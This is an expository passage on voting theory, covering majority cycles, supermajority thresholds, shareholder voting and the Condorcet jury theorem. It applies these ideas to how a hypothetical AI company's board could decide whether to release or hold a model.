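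Separate votes can also add up to a package that nobody wanted. Miller gives an example with five voters and three yes-or-no issues, where the majority's choices form a combination that none of the five would have picked. Voting issue by issue also works badly when the issues depend on each other, as when a director wants heavy spending only if there is enough time to use the money.

A company could instead fix its agenda in the charter, before anyone knows which options will come up. That stops a chair from tailoring the order to directors' current preferences, but it still favours some options over others. A late place in the order helps an option if directors vote honestly, because it has fewer rivals left to beat, but an early place helps it if they look ahead and vote strategically. So if the default always enters last, as in ordinary parliamentary procedure, it is more likely to win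 when directors vote honestly than when they vote strategically.

Ranked ballots give a board more information. If there is a Condorcet winner, the board can adopt it, and if there isn't, it can apply a tie-breaking method it has agreed in advance. One such method, which Miller thinks Condorcet might have favoured, is to ignore the narrowest majority in the circle. In Miller's example with 100 voters, Labour beats the Liberals by 80 to 20, the Liberals beat the Conservatives by 66 to 34, and the Conservatives beat Labour by only 54 to 46. Setting aside that last result makes Labour the winner. The Ranked Pairs and Schulze methods extend this idea to larger numbers of options.

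The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods* covers about 4,000 real elections and generally finds that methods based on Condorcet's pairs and instant-runoff voting perform best. For a small board, though, ranked methods have two drawbacks. The majorities in a cycle may be equally large, as they are among the three pairs of directors, which leaves no weakest majority to remove. Directors can also misreport their rankings to create a cycle and stop an option that would otherwise have won. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* lists some cruder ways for by-laws to deal with a cycle, including further discussion, dividing the motion into parts and giving the chair a casting vote.

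A board could decide by lottery, drawing one director's ballot at random and adopting its first choice. No director would then have a reason to lie about their ranking. But if six directors wanted to hold the model and one wanted to release it, there would be a one-in-seven chance of release, and few people would accept that for a decision they can't reverse. The board could instead use a lottery only to set the order of voting, and only after ranked ballots have revealed a cycle. Each of the three options would then have an equal chance of winning, and an option that loses to every other could never win.

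Requiring a supermajority can also stop a cycle, although it gives the default an advantage.

### How often cycles happen

If voters ranked the options at random, cycles would be fairly common. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) have no Condorcet winner. With very many voters, the figure is about 9% for three options and about 50% for eleven. Miller calls this a worst case, because real rankings aren't random and even a weak tendency towards single-peaked preferences makes cycles much rarer.

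The best evidence from elections suggests that majority cycles are rare. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which more than 400,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented an overall winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five formed a cycle.

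This happened even though voters' views didn't fall along a single line. Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe people's ratings in about half of the elections, and two in another third. So cycles can be extremely rare even when Plott's condition almost certainly fails. But these voters were choosing among a few parties whose positions they couldn't change. A director who dislikes how a vote is going can write a new proposal, and McKelvey's chains consist of new proposals.

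The evidence from legislatures, where members do write proposals, is much less clear. The political scientist William Riker claimed to have found several cycles there, including one over the Powell amendment. Gerry Mackie disputes many of them, but Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates the case against Riker.

In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why majority decisions are so stable when the theory predicts so little stability. Part of the answer is that it takes many votes to move a plan far from the centre. A median line is a straight line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and the *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. A single vote can move a plan away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. For Ruth, Omar and Ines the radius is about 1.8, so one vote can move the plan outwards by up to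 about 3.5 units. If their ideals were close to Plott's symmetry and the radius were only 0.1, a move of six units would take at least 30 votes, so many that somebody would surely notice. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, concludes that it is much easier to steer a group towards the centre than away from it.

Voters who look ahead narrow the possibilities further. Option A *covers* option B if A beats B and also beats everything B beats. The plan for 6 months and $60 million covers the one for 10 months and $100 million, since all three people prefer it. Several realistic procedures, including strategic voting on amendments, lead only to options that nothing covers. Miller reports that these options all lie within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre, which makes the most extreme outcomes allowed by McKelvey's theorem unlikely. This doesn't help the three pairs of directors,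 because none of their options covers another.

Caution might keep voters from going in circles. In Rubinstein (1980), *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, voters refuse to support a change if a majority could then replace it with something they like less than what they have now. Suppose the model is on hold. The testers would prefer a tested release, but the sellers and sceptics could then vote to release at once, which the testers like least. So the testers don't support the change. The same reasoning would keep "release now" or testing in place once the board had adopted it. Rubinstein admits that voters who refuse a change for this reason may still end up with the outcome they fear.

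Crès and Tvede explain this differently, arguing that people often can't compare two plans or are attached to the existing one. An ordinary voter in the two-dimensional example will support a small change in any direction less than 90 degrees from the direction of their ideal. If everyone supported only changes within 45 degrees, there would always be a plan that no majority wanted to replace, however many dimensions there were. With two dimensions, any limit below 60 degrees is enough. Under such a limit, Omar wouldn't have voted for the first change in the chain, because cutting the spending moved the plan at 63 degrees to the direction he wanted, and the chain wouldn't have started without his vote.

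None of this would help much in a dispute over how to divide something. Suppose three research teams have one vote each on how to share ten units of computing power. A split of 3, 3 and 4 loses to 4, 4 and 2, which loses to 2, 5 and 3, which loses to the original split. Whenever one division beats another, there is a third that beats the winner but loses to the loser. Boards are therefore most exposed to cycles when a plan for releasing a model also settles which teams get the computers or who gets the profits. A board can reduce this risk by keeping those questions out of the vote on release, but it then gives up the chance to win over opponents by offering them a share.

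## Setting a threshold high enough for a decision to stand

Three research teams that divide computing power by majority vote never settle on a division. If a new division required all three votes, the current one would stand. A supermajority requirement stops a cycle of votes by making each change harder to pass. It also makes bad plans harder to replace, so it helps to know the lowest threshold that stops the cycle.

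### How the threshold rises with the number of dimensions

*Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) shows that when options vary in d dimensions, a stable outcome exists for every possible set of preferences if and only if overturning it takes more than d/(d + 1) of the votes. That is more than one half for one dimension, more than two thirds for two, and more than nine tenths for nine.

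The theorem requires the set of options to be compact, which means that it has limits and includes them, and convex, which means that any mixture of two options is also an option. For example, if the company can wait two months and spend $40 million, or wait eight months and spend $80 million, it must also be able to wait five months and spend $60 million. Voters' preferences must be continuous and convex. Preferences are convex if anyone who prefers each of two plans to the current one also prefers every mixture of the two.

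The example of the research teams shows why a lower threshold can fail. When three teams divide a fixed amount, the decision has two dimensions, because any two shares determine the third. Two teams can always gain by splitting the share of a team that has something, so no division is safe if two thirds of the votes can change it. With ten teams, the decision has nine dimensions, and nine teams can always gain by splitting the share of a tenth that has something. A division is then safe only if changing it takes all ten votes.

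Changing a plan must take more than two thirds of the votes to guarantee that some plan will stand when a board votes on two quantities, as Ruth, Omar and Ines did. Any two of them make up exactly two thirds, so a charter that asked for "at least two thirds" would leave them replacing one plan with another indefinitely. On a board of nine, the same wording would let six directors change a plan, but the guarantee requires a threshold of seven.

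The proof that more than d/(d + 1) is always enough relies on the overlap between large coalitions. In one dimension, suppose the current delay is three months. One majority would change it to five months, and another would change it to one month. Any two majorities share a member, who would have to prefer both five months and one month to three. Convex preferences rule this out because three months lies between the two.

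In two dimensions, three alternatives can surround a plan, as the corners of a triangle surround a point inside it. Suppose more than two thirds of the voters support each alternative over the plan. Fewer than one third then oppose each one, so the three groups of opponents can't include every voter, and at least one voter must support all three alternatives. But the plan is a mixture of the three, so that voter would have to prefer the plan to itself, which is impossible. In d dimensions, if any number of alternatives surround a plan, d + 1 of them are enough to do so, and the same argument applies when more than d/(d + 1) of the voters support each one.

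So the alternatives that would defeat a plan can never surround it. But according to a fixed-point theorem, if every plan could be defeated, at least one would be surrounded by the alternatives that defeat it. That is impossible, so at least one plan can't be defeated.

A director can easily have preferences that aren't convex. For example, a director who thinks three months of testing would lose customers without finding the fault might prefer either an immediate release or a year's delay to a three-month delay. This director could belong to both the majority for a shorter delay and the majority for a longer one. The guarantee then fails, even in one dimension.

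### Choosing from a short list

Boards often choose from a list of options that can't be mixed. Greenberg used the main theorem to show that with T such options, a stable outcome is guaranteed only if a change requires more than (T − 1)/T of the votes. With three options, a change again requires more than two thirds.

Kenjiro Nakamura's theorem, which *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) extends, starts from the coalitions that can win a vote. The smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common is now called the Nakamura number, and a stable outcome is certain as long as there are fewer options than that. If three options form a cycle, a winning coalition supports each step, and anyone who belonged to all three coalitions would have circular preferences.

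Suppose a board of seven requires five votes. Each winning coalition leaves out at most two directors, so any three leave out at most six, and at least one director belongs to all three. With four coalitions, every director can be left out of at least one, so the Nakamura number is four and the board can safely vote on three options. The table gives the limits for each rule.

| Votes needed for a change | Longest safe list of options | Most dimensions that are safe |
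|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | No limit | No limit |

The two limits always differ by one, and *Unifying voting theory from Nakamura’s to Greenberg’s theorems* gives a common explanation for both results.

A five-vote rule would have ended the cycle among the sellers, testers and sceptics. Each of their majorities had four votes, so none could have replaced the default, and the model would have stayed on hold. But if the default had been "release now", the same directors would have released it under the same rule. All three options are stable under a five-vote rule, and the theorems give no reason to prefer one over the others.

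### When 64% is enough

Greenberg's threshold approaches unanimity as dimensions are added because it has to work for even the worst pattern of disagreement. Caplin and Nalebuff's *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) shows that if people's attitudes are fairly similar, a 64% threshold eliminates all cycles, however many dimensions there are. Their *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) extends the result to a wider range of opinion and shows that no alternative can defeat the average voter's preferred plan at that threshold.

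Suppose plans are points in a two-dimensional space, and each voter has an ideal plan and prefers whichever of two plans is closer to it. If somebody proposes replacing the average of these ideals with another plan, the supporters are the voters whose ideals lie on the new plan's side of the line halfway between the two. There are never more of them than there are voters on the same side of a parallel line through the average. So the average plan can't be defeated if no straight line through it has enough voters on one side to meet the threshold. In three dimensions, the same holds with planes instead of lines.

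Suppose opinion is spread evenly over a triangle. A cut parallel to the base through the centre of mass, a third of the way up, leaves a triangle on top with two thirds of the height and therefore four ninths of the area. The other five ninths (55.6%) lie below the cut, and no other cut through the centre divides the triangle more unevenly. *Splitting a convex set through its center* (2009) describes the same cut for a tetrahedron, where the larger piece has 37/64 of the volume (57.8%).

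Branko Grünbaum proved that no convex shape does worse than these. In d dimensions, the larger piece has at most 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume. As d grows, this maximum approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2% (e is about 2.718).

| Dimensions | Threshold for any convex preferences | Threshold if opinion is spread evenly over a convex shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
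| 9 | 90% | 61.3% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | 63.2% |

Opinion can be spread unevenly, as long as the density of voters is log-concave, meaning that the density halfway between any two positions is at least the square root of the product of the densities at those positions. For example, if there are four voters per square unit at one position and one at another, there must be at least two per square unit halfway between them. A bell curve is log-concave. Meyer, Nazarov and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Grünbaum Inequality*, credit Lovász and Vempala with the corresponding inequality, under which each side of a cut through the average holds more than 1/e of the total, or about 36.8%.

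Polarised opinion can fail the test because too few people are in the middle. Two equally large, bell-shaped camps with the same spread pass only if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. A stable plan can still exist when opinion fails the test. If the two camps mirror each other, every cut through the midpoint divides the voters in half, so a plan there survives even a simple majority vote. If one camp has 70% of the voters and the other has 30%, the average plan may lose, but the larger camp's ideal plan is stable.

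A 64% threshold can fail when voters form three tight camps. Suppose a company asks 100,000 people how long it should delay a model and how much it should spend on safety. A third have ideals very close to Ruth's, a third to Omar's and a third to Ines's. Whatever plan is chosen, two of the camps can agree on another they both prefer. Together they have about 67% of the votes, which is enough to replace the plan.

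The people who argue about AI in public probably hold stronger views than most. Their argument often sounds like a contest between camps that want speed, a long pause, or much stricter safeguards at the present pace. A survey could test the condition by asking for each person's preferred delay and safety budget instead of whether they are for or against AI.

The 64% result also needs an electorate large enough for voters' preferences to form a nearly continuous spread, and the preferences of seven directors are only seven separate points. On a seven-member board, 64% and two thirds both round up to five votes, which guarantees a stable outcome only when the decision has at most two dimensions.

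### Voting by shareholders who also trade

Shareholders differ from a fixed committee because they can buy and sell their votes along with their shares. Tvede and Crès proved in 2005 that trade lowers the threshold they need. In their model, people trade shares and firms choose plans today, and one of S states happens tomorrow. A plan specifies how much the firm invests now and what it pays out in each state. For a threshold ρ (the Greek letter rho), the economy is in a stable equilibrium when three things are true:

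- Every person holds the portfolio they like best, given the share prices and the firms' plans.
- The shares that people want to hold add up to the shares that exist.
- In no firm would the holders of more than ρ of the shares be better off with another plan the firm could adopt, given the other firms' plans.

With J firms, every economy that satisfies their assumptions has such an equilibrium if and only if ρ is at least (S − J)/(S − J + 1). This is Greenberg's fraction with d replaced by S − J, the number of dimensions in which shareholders still disagree after trading.

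Shareholders vote on plans, and each plan has a payout for every state. A stable plan must be efficient, meaning the firm can't raise one payout without lowering another or investing more. Every efficient plan is the most valuable one at some set of state prices, which are the values the firm puts on $1 in each state. The firm can therefore choose a plan by choosing prices.

Each shareholder wants the firm to use their own shadow prices. Tvede and Crès show that if a change of plan benefits a group of shareholders, a small shift in the firm's prices will bring them closer to the shadow prices of everyone in the group. The reverse also holds if production possibilities have a smooth boundary, so a vote over plans is equivalent to a vote over prices. Each shareholder's ideal point in that vote is their own shadow prices, just as Ruth, Omar and Ines each had an ideal combination of delay and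 spending. After trade, these ideal points lie in at most S − J dimensions, and Greenberg's theorem gives the threshold, with someone who owns 300 shares counted as 300 voters.

A new plan also changes share prices, portfolios and shadow prices, so the vote and the market must reach equilibrium together. Tvede and Crès treat the economy as a game played by the consumers, the firms, a group of shareholders for each firm, and an auctioneer who sets prices. They use a fixed-point theorem to show that the game has an equilibrium, in which no player would change their choice.

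### Four states and two firms

Suppose there is a fourth state besides the boom, displacement and catastrophe, a stall in which AI stops improving. There are two firms. An AI company pays $100 a share in a boom or in displacement and nothing otherwise. A firm that sells backup systems without AI pays $100 a share in a stall or after a catastrophe. Four investors each own a quarter of the AI company and have these shadow prices, in cents for $1.

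| Investor | Boom | Displacement | Stall | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators' pension fund | 10 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Founder | 40 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Insurer | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Chip maker | 20 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Average | 22.5 | 27.5 | 21.25 | 18.75 |

Trade has led all four investors to value the AI company's share at $50 and the other firm's at $40, so each investor's first two prices add up to 50 cents and the last two to 40 cents. Once we know an investor's prices for a boom and a stall, we know the other two. The disagreement therefore has 4 − 2 = 2 dimensions, and the threshold is two thirds.

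Two investors have only half the votes, but any three have 75% and can change the plan. The only safe set of prices is 20 cents for a boom, 30 for displacement, 20 for a stall and 20 for a catastrophe. These prices lie between the pension fund's and the founder's, and also between the insurer's and the chip maker's. If the company uses them to choose its plan, no change can please both investors in either pair, so at most two investors can support any change.

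In this example, a plan chosen at the average prices loses a vote, although those prices are a more obvious choice and the economist Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that firms should use them. Suppose someone proposes a small change to that plan that gives up 11 cents a share in a boom for 9 cents more in displacement, which breaks even at the average prices. The pension fund gains 2.5 cents a share, the insurer and the chip maker gain half a cent each, and the founder loses 3.5 cents, so three quarters of the shares vote for the change. Tvede and Crès use a similar diagram with four equal shareholders to show that the stable prices and the average prices can differ.

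If the pension fund, the founder and the insurer were the only owners, with a third of the shares each, two of them could always agree on a change to any plan. For a plan to stand, a change would have to require more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three investors would have to agree. Tvede and Crès use the same construction to prove that their bound can't be lower in general. They take one more shareholder than there are dimensions of disagreement and choose the shadow prices so that all but one shareholder can always agree on a change.

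The theorem's bound is the same whether shareholders vote before, during or after trading, provided that each shareholder expects a new plan to change the share price in line with their own shadow prices. But the proof assumes that people can sell unlimited numbers of shares they don't own, and even consume negative amounts.

### The average shareholder's plan

For a company facing many missing markets, the bound is close to unanimity. With 100 states and two firms, it is 98/99, or about 99%. A board that needed this much support could hardly change anything.

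Drèze's plan can stand with a much lower threshold when there are many shareholders and their circumstances vary smoothly. Crès and Tvede show this in a 2009 model whose investors weigh the average payout against its variability. They apply Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem to the shareholders' incomes and tastes. If these are spread evenly over a convex region, the threshold is about 61% with four states and about 63% with 100. The plan also meets the basic conditions for the best result that the existing markets allow. Crès and Tvede find it remarkable that a majority vote can support such a plan, since voting rules don't usually ensure a good outcome.

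Crès (2000), in *Majority Stable Production Equilibria*, calculated thresholds for a simple model of this kind and found they were always below 64%. They were lowest when people could use the firms' shares to reproduce the consumption that each firm's average shareholder would ideally choose. They fell when shareholders held similar beliefs about the probabilities of the states, and rose when shareholders were pessimistic. A simple majority was enough if there was one fewer firm than states, or if opinion was symmetric and there were more than half as many firms as states. Crès's later paper, *A Geometric Study of Shareholders' Voting in Incomplete Markets*, gave a simple geometric argument for the first of these cases.

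These results, like the general 64% theorem, depend on a smooth spread of opinion. The four investors in the table are too few and too far apart to form one, which is why the average plan lost there by three to one.

### When shareholders expect the plan to change

All these calculations assume that shareholders expect the current plan to last. Crès and Tvede also ask what happens if shareholders expect a rival plan to win. Investors who prefer the rival plan buy shares, and those who prefer the current one sell, so the rival plan gains votes before anyone casts a ballot.

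Suppose there is one company and only two possible states, a boom and displacement. Half of the investors would have plenty of income in a boom and too little in displacement, and the other half are in the opposite position. Plan A pays 96 cents in a boom and 28 cents in displacement, while Plan B pays 28 cents in a boom and 96 cents in displacement. Investors who would be short of income in displacement prefer Plan B because it insures them.

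If everybody expects Plan B to win, the half of investors who favor it end up with 84% of the shares and vote it in. If everybody then expects Plan A to win, the other half buy the shares and vote for Plan A with the same majority. The company can go back and forth between two plans, although the original voting paradox needed three options. Neither a two-thirds threshold nor an 80% threshold would stop this.

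More extreme plans produce larger majorities. For any threshold below unanimity, Crès and Tvede can construct an economy in which two plans each defeat the other. Each plan would survive a simple majority vote if shareholders expected it to last, so its survival depends only on that expectation.

The effect is much weaker when some investors hold views in the middle. If investors are spread evenly between the two extremes, raising the threshold from 50% to about 53% is enough. The rival plan then can't win even if everyone expects it to, so nobody has a reason to expect it. The companies at risk are therefore those with sharply divided shareholders, and raising the threshold may not help them.

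A company could avoid the problem by deciding on its plan before shareholders trade, so that expectations about the vote don't affect who can vote. But the 64% result would then hold only if the original ownership were smoothly spread, which is unlikely at a young company where the founders and a few early investors hold large blocks. Alternatively, the company could fix the list of voters before it announces a proposal. That should keep trading from changing the result, although some voters may have sold their shares by the time they vote.

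### What else a high threshold protects

A threshold high enough to guarantee at least one stable outcome usually makes many outcomes stable. The seven directors' ideal delays were 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The table lists the delays that no proposal can defeat under each rule.

| Votes needed for a change | Stable delays |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months |
| 5 | Anything from 2 to 6 months |
| 6 | Anything from 1 to 9 months |
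| 7 | Anything from 0 to 12 months |

Raising the threshold from four votes to five gains the board nothing here, because a vote on one quantity was already stable at four. But if the current delay is six months, a threshold of five keeps it there even though four directors want a shorter one.

The higher threshold also changes which directors determine the result. Under simple majority rule, the director who wants three months decides it. When a change takes five votes, the directors who want two months and six months set the limits. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, studies a committee that keeps voting on two alternatives until one wins a supermajority, with each delay leaving members worse off. There too, power shifts from the median voter to more extreme ones. Kwiek doesn't conclude that simple majorities are best, since they ignore how strongly people feel.

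With two dimensions, even more plans can get stuck. Ruth, Omar and Ines need unanimity to guarantee a stable plan, but unanimity makes every plan in the triangle between their ideals stable, including Omar's ideal of 10 months and $40 million. Ruth and Ines would both much prefer 4 months and $70 million, but Omar can block it. A plan can also be stable because it suits the voters, even though it harms everyone else.

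If a group can't assemble a large enough coalition, it may stop making decisions. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) models a polarised parliament in which no party can reach a two-thirds threshold alone. Adding independent legislators does little harm at first, but beyond a certain number, a supermajority becomes so unlikely that almost nothing passes. How much this matters for a risky AI project depends on whether doing nothing is safer than acting, which in turn depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

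The number of dimensions in a real decision is also unclear. With four states and two firms, the threshold for shareholders is two thirds. If an economist distinguishes ten kinds each of displacement, boom, stall and catastrophe, the 40 states raise the threshold to 38/39, or 97%, although nothing about the company has changed. An earlier version of Tvede and Crès's paper partly addresses this problem by also counting the dimensions in which a firm can vary its efficient plans and using whichever count is smaller. If the company can adjust only the pace of release and the safety budget, two thirds is enough, however many states the economist distinguishes.

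Voters' opinions may have fewer dimensions than the plans. A release plan could specify nine quantities, including the price, the number of early customers and the length of outside testing. But if everyone who wants a longer delay also wants the other quantities changed in the same proportions, with more testing and fewer customers, their ideal plans all lie on one line. If they also judge plans by distance from their ideal, the median ideal plan beats every other plan, and a simple majority is enough for the decision to stand.

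A board that knows its members' views can measure how stable each plan is. For each plan, it finds the largest share of votes that any alternative would win against that plan. Theorists call this share the Simpson-Kramer score, and the plan with the lowest score is the hardest to defeat. With the seven directors, a three-month delay scores 3/7, while with Ruth, Omar and Ines, every plan scores at least 2/3. But a company has to write its threshold into the charter before it knows what future directors will want, so it can't rely on these scores and has to allow for worse disagreements than the present one.

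## Setting the threshold and the default by the cost of mistakes

A high threshold can make a decision stable without making it right. Suppose the seven directors all want to release the model if it is safe and hold it if it isn't, and disagree only about whether it is safe. Each vote is then evidence about the model's safety, and the board can look for the threshold that leads to the least harm from mistakes.

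### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose each director judges a project correctly with probability p, regardless of whether it is safe or dangerous, and their errors are independent, so one director's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Condorcet argued in 1785 that if p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.7, one director is right 70% of the time, while a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three directors and 87% with seven. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a short proof.

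Two people who join a group with an odd number of members can change its result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both of them oppose it. Accuracy rises because they correct a wrong majority p/(1 − p) times as often as they overturn a right one, or seven times for every three when p = 0.7.

If p, each voter's chance of being right, is below one half, larger groups do worse. With p = 0.3, a majority vote among seven people is right only 13% of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that when the assumption about competence fails, a group can become almost certain to choose the wrong option as it grows.

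### How many votes a risky project should need

Simple majority rule treats approving a dangerous project and blocking a safe one as equally bad mistakes. Suppose the first is R times as bad as the second. Nitzan and Paroush's *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984) works out how the best threshold depends on the bias towards the status quo, the voters' ability and the size of the group. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* fully derives a more general rule.

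Start from even odds that the project is safe. A director is p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote yes on a safe project as on a dangerous one, so each yes multiplies the odds of safety by that amount and each no divides them by it. Approval is the better choice when the final odds are above R, which happens when

(yes votes − no votes) × ln(p/(1 − p)) > ln R,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For p = 0.7, ln(p/(1 − p)) is 0.847. If R = 10, ln R is 2.303, so the yes votes must outnumber the no votes by more than 2.72. A vote of four to three falls short, but five to two is enough. If R = 100, the margin must exceed 5.44, so six to one falls short and all seven directors must vote yes. If R = 1,000, the margin must exceed 8.15, which is impossible with seven directors.

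The error rates confirm this. The table lists them for each rule, along with the values of R for which that rule has the lowest expected cost.

| Votes needed to approve | Approves a dangerous project | Blocks a safe project | Best when R is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.9% | 35.3% | 2.3 to 12.7 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 67.1% | 12.7 to 69 |
| 7 | 0.02% | 91.8% | 69 to 377 |
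| Never approve | 0% | 100% | Above 377 |

Ruth and Omar thought a disaster would do 19 times as much harm as a successful release would do good, and Ines thought 99 times. On these figures, Ruth and Omar should want a six-vote rule and Ines should want unanimity. *Commitee decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006) handles such differences by adding up all the members' losses from each mistake. If these three were typical of the board and put the same value on a successful release, the combined ratio would be about 46, which calls for six votes.

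### When no vote is enough

At R = 1,000, the board should approve only if the chance of danger is below about 1 in 1,000. Even a unanimous vote to approve leaves that chance at 1 in 378, so the board should hold the model however the directors vote. Seven opinions of this quality are too little evidence for a decision with such high stakes.

A unanimous vote of nine directors would be enough to justify approval, as would a six-to-one vote among directors who are right 80% of the time. Favourable evidence gathered before the vote also lowers the required majority, because Dietrich's formula subtracts the logarithm of the odds of safety before the vote from ln R. If earlier tests had already put those odds at 99 to 1, five votes out of seven would be enough even at R = 1,000. For a catastrophic risk, most of the case for safety therefore has to exist before anyone votes. The directors also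 must not count the evidence twice, by starting from the favourable odds and then voting yes because of the same tests.

The cut-off is sensitive to small changes in the directors' assumed reliability. If each director were right 73% of the time instead of 70%, a unanimous vote would be enough at R = 1,000. Nobody can measure a director's reliability that precisely, especially for a new kind of project. At R = 1,000,000 and 70% reliability, approval would take 17 more yes votes than no votes, and all the votes would have to be independent. Some people would consider extinction even worse than that, and the formula would only confirm their view that no vote could justify the risk.

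The calculation also assumes that directors recognise danger as well as they recognise safety, but a fault that appears only in rare conditions is easy to miss. If each director correctly passes a safe model 90% of the time but spots a dangerous one only 60% of the time, a yes vote multiplies the odds of safety by 2.25 and a no vote divides them by 6. At R = 10, the board would then need six votes instead of five, even though its directors are right more often on average than before.

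The formula requires a fixed margin of votes, so the required share falls as the group grows. With p = 0.7 and R = 1,000, nine independent voters must be unanimous, but 505 votes to 496 would be enough among 1,001. Laslier and Weibull prove that when voters recognise safety and danger equally well, the best threshold approaches one half as the group grows, however unequal the costs of the two mistakes. Real voters are not independent, which is why it is hard to believe that a vote of 505 to 496 could show a project to be safe.

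### Directors who read the same report

Dietrich calls independence a "quite radical" assumption. It requires people to base their votes on evidence that doesn't overlap, a much stronger condition than voting in secret. Seven directors of an AI company will probably read the same safety report, written by the same staff. If they all follow a report that is right 70% of the time, their unanimous vote is no stronger evidence than a single vote, and the chance of danger is still 30%.

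Even a small chance that all seven directors are following the report can change the decision. Suppose that chance is one in ten, and that otherwise they judge independently. A unanimous yes then puts the odds of safety at less than 5 to 1, compared with 377 to 1 if they were certain to be independent. A vote of six to one still gives 69 to 1, because the single no shows that they weren't all following the report. So at R = 10 the board should approve on a vote of six to one, but not on a unanimous yes.

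*When consensus acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about courts whose judges may have been captured. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted defendants when every judge voted to convict. A company could hardly put such a rule in its charter, since one director could get a project approved by casting a sham vote against it. It could instead ask directors to examine different evidence, or send them separate reviews by people who haven't spoken to each other.

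The jury theorem can still hold when voters' judgments are linked. Ladha proved a version for such voters in 1992, and *More, better or different?* (2024) reviews it alongside other versions. But the seven-director thresholds are too low if the directors share most of their evidence.

### Why unanimity can weaken a yes vote

Under unanimity, a director's vote changes the result only if the other six vote yes. Suppose R = 10 and one director has seen something worrying. If the others are voting honestly, their six yes votes and this director's own doubt together put the odds of safety at 69 to 1. Those odds are high enough for approval, so the director votes yes. Other worried directors can reason in the same way, which makes a yes vote weaker evidence of what any of them saw.

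In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) developed this argument for juries that must be unanimous to convict. They showed that unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with jury size.

Their reasoning applies to the board of seven. In an equilibrium, nobody would do better by voting differently. In the symmetric equilibrium at R = 10, a worried director votes yes about 22% of the time. The board then approves 0.39% of dangerous projects, 18 times the rate under honest voting, and still blocks 85% of safe ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a worried director votes yes 70% of the time, and the board approves 19% of dangerous projects and blocks 48% of safe ones. A simple majority rule would make each mistake only 13% of the time.

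The problem remains even when each director's evidence isn't reduced to a plain yes or no. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) lets voters have any degree of confidence, and mentions a company board approving an investment as one application. In its model, the chance of a mistake falls to zero as the group grows under every fixed threshold except unanimity.

Unanimity can still be a reasonable choice for a small board. At R = 100, the worried director would still vote no, because odds of 69 to 1 aren't good enough. Laslier and Weibull show that when members share the same beliefs and costs, honest voting is an equilibrium if and only if the threshold is the best one for those costs. Strategic voting becomes a problem at R = 10 because the charter requires seven votes when the stakes justify five. If the directors weigh the costs differently, there may be no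 threshold that suits them all. Under unanimity, for example, Ruth would have a reason to suppress her doubts, but Ines wouldn't.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied that real juries can talk before they vote and can fail to reach a verdict. Members can reveal what they know in a non-binding straw vote, and those with the same aims should then agree. But Laslier and Weibull point out that members with extreme preferences may hide their evidence in the straw vote too. They find that publishing each person's vote afterwards can encourage honesty if members care about their reputations.

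Experiments support Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions about individual votes more than their prediction about group decisions. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three and six people decide by majority or unanimity, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

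Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules. Without discussion, the rules produced significantly different results, broadly as theory predicted. Discussion made the results much more alike and improved decisions under every rule. A board of directors can talk for hours, so it is more like the groups that deliberated, and strategic voting is probably a smaller danger for it than shared evidence. But once seven directors have agreed through discussion, their votes are no longer seven independent judgments. The board can record each director's independent judgment in a private ballot before the discussion starts.

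### Approval to proceed and approval to stop

A supermajority rule protects the default, so the same threshold can make a board cautious or reckless. For example, a charter with a five-of-seven threshold could require five directors to approve training before it proceeds, or it could let training continue unless five directors vote to stop it.

| | Five votes to proceed | Five votes to stop |
|---|---|---|
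| Four directors see danger, three don't | Stops | Continues |
| Three directors see danger, four don't | Stops | Continues |
| Chance that a dangerous project goes ahead | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| Chance that the board stops a safe project | 35.3% | 2.9% |

At R = 10, the second charter's mistakes do between five and six times as much harm as the first's. The second charter would make sense only if stopping a safe project were several times worse than continuing a dangerous one. A charter that makes continuing the default can still give the right results, but only if it lets a minority of three stop the project.

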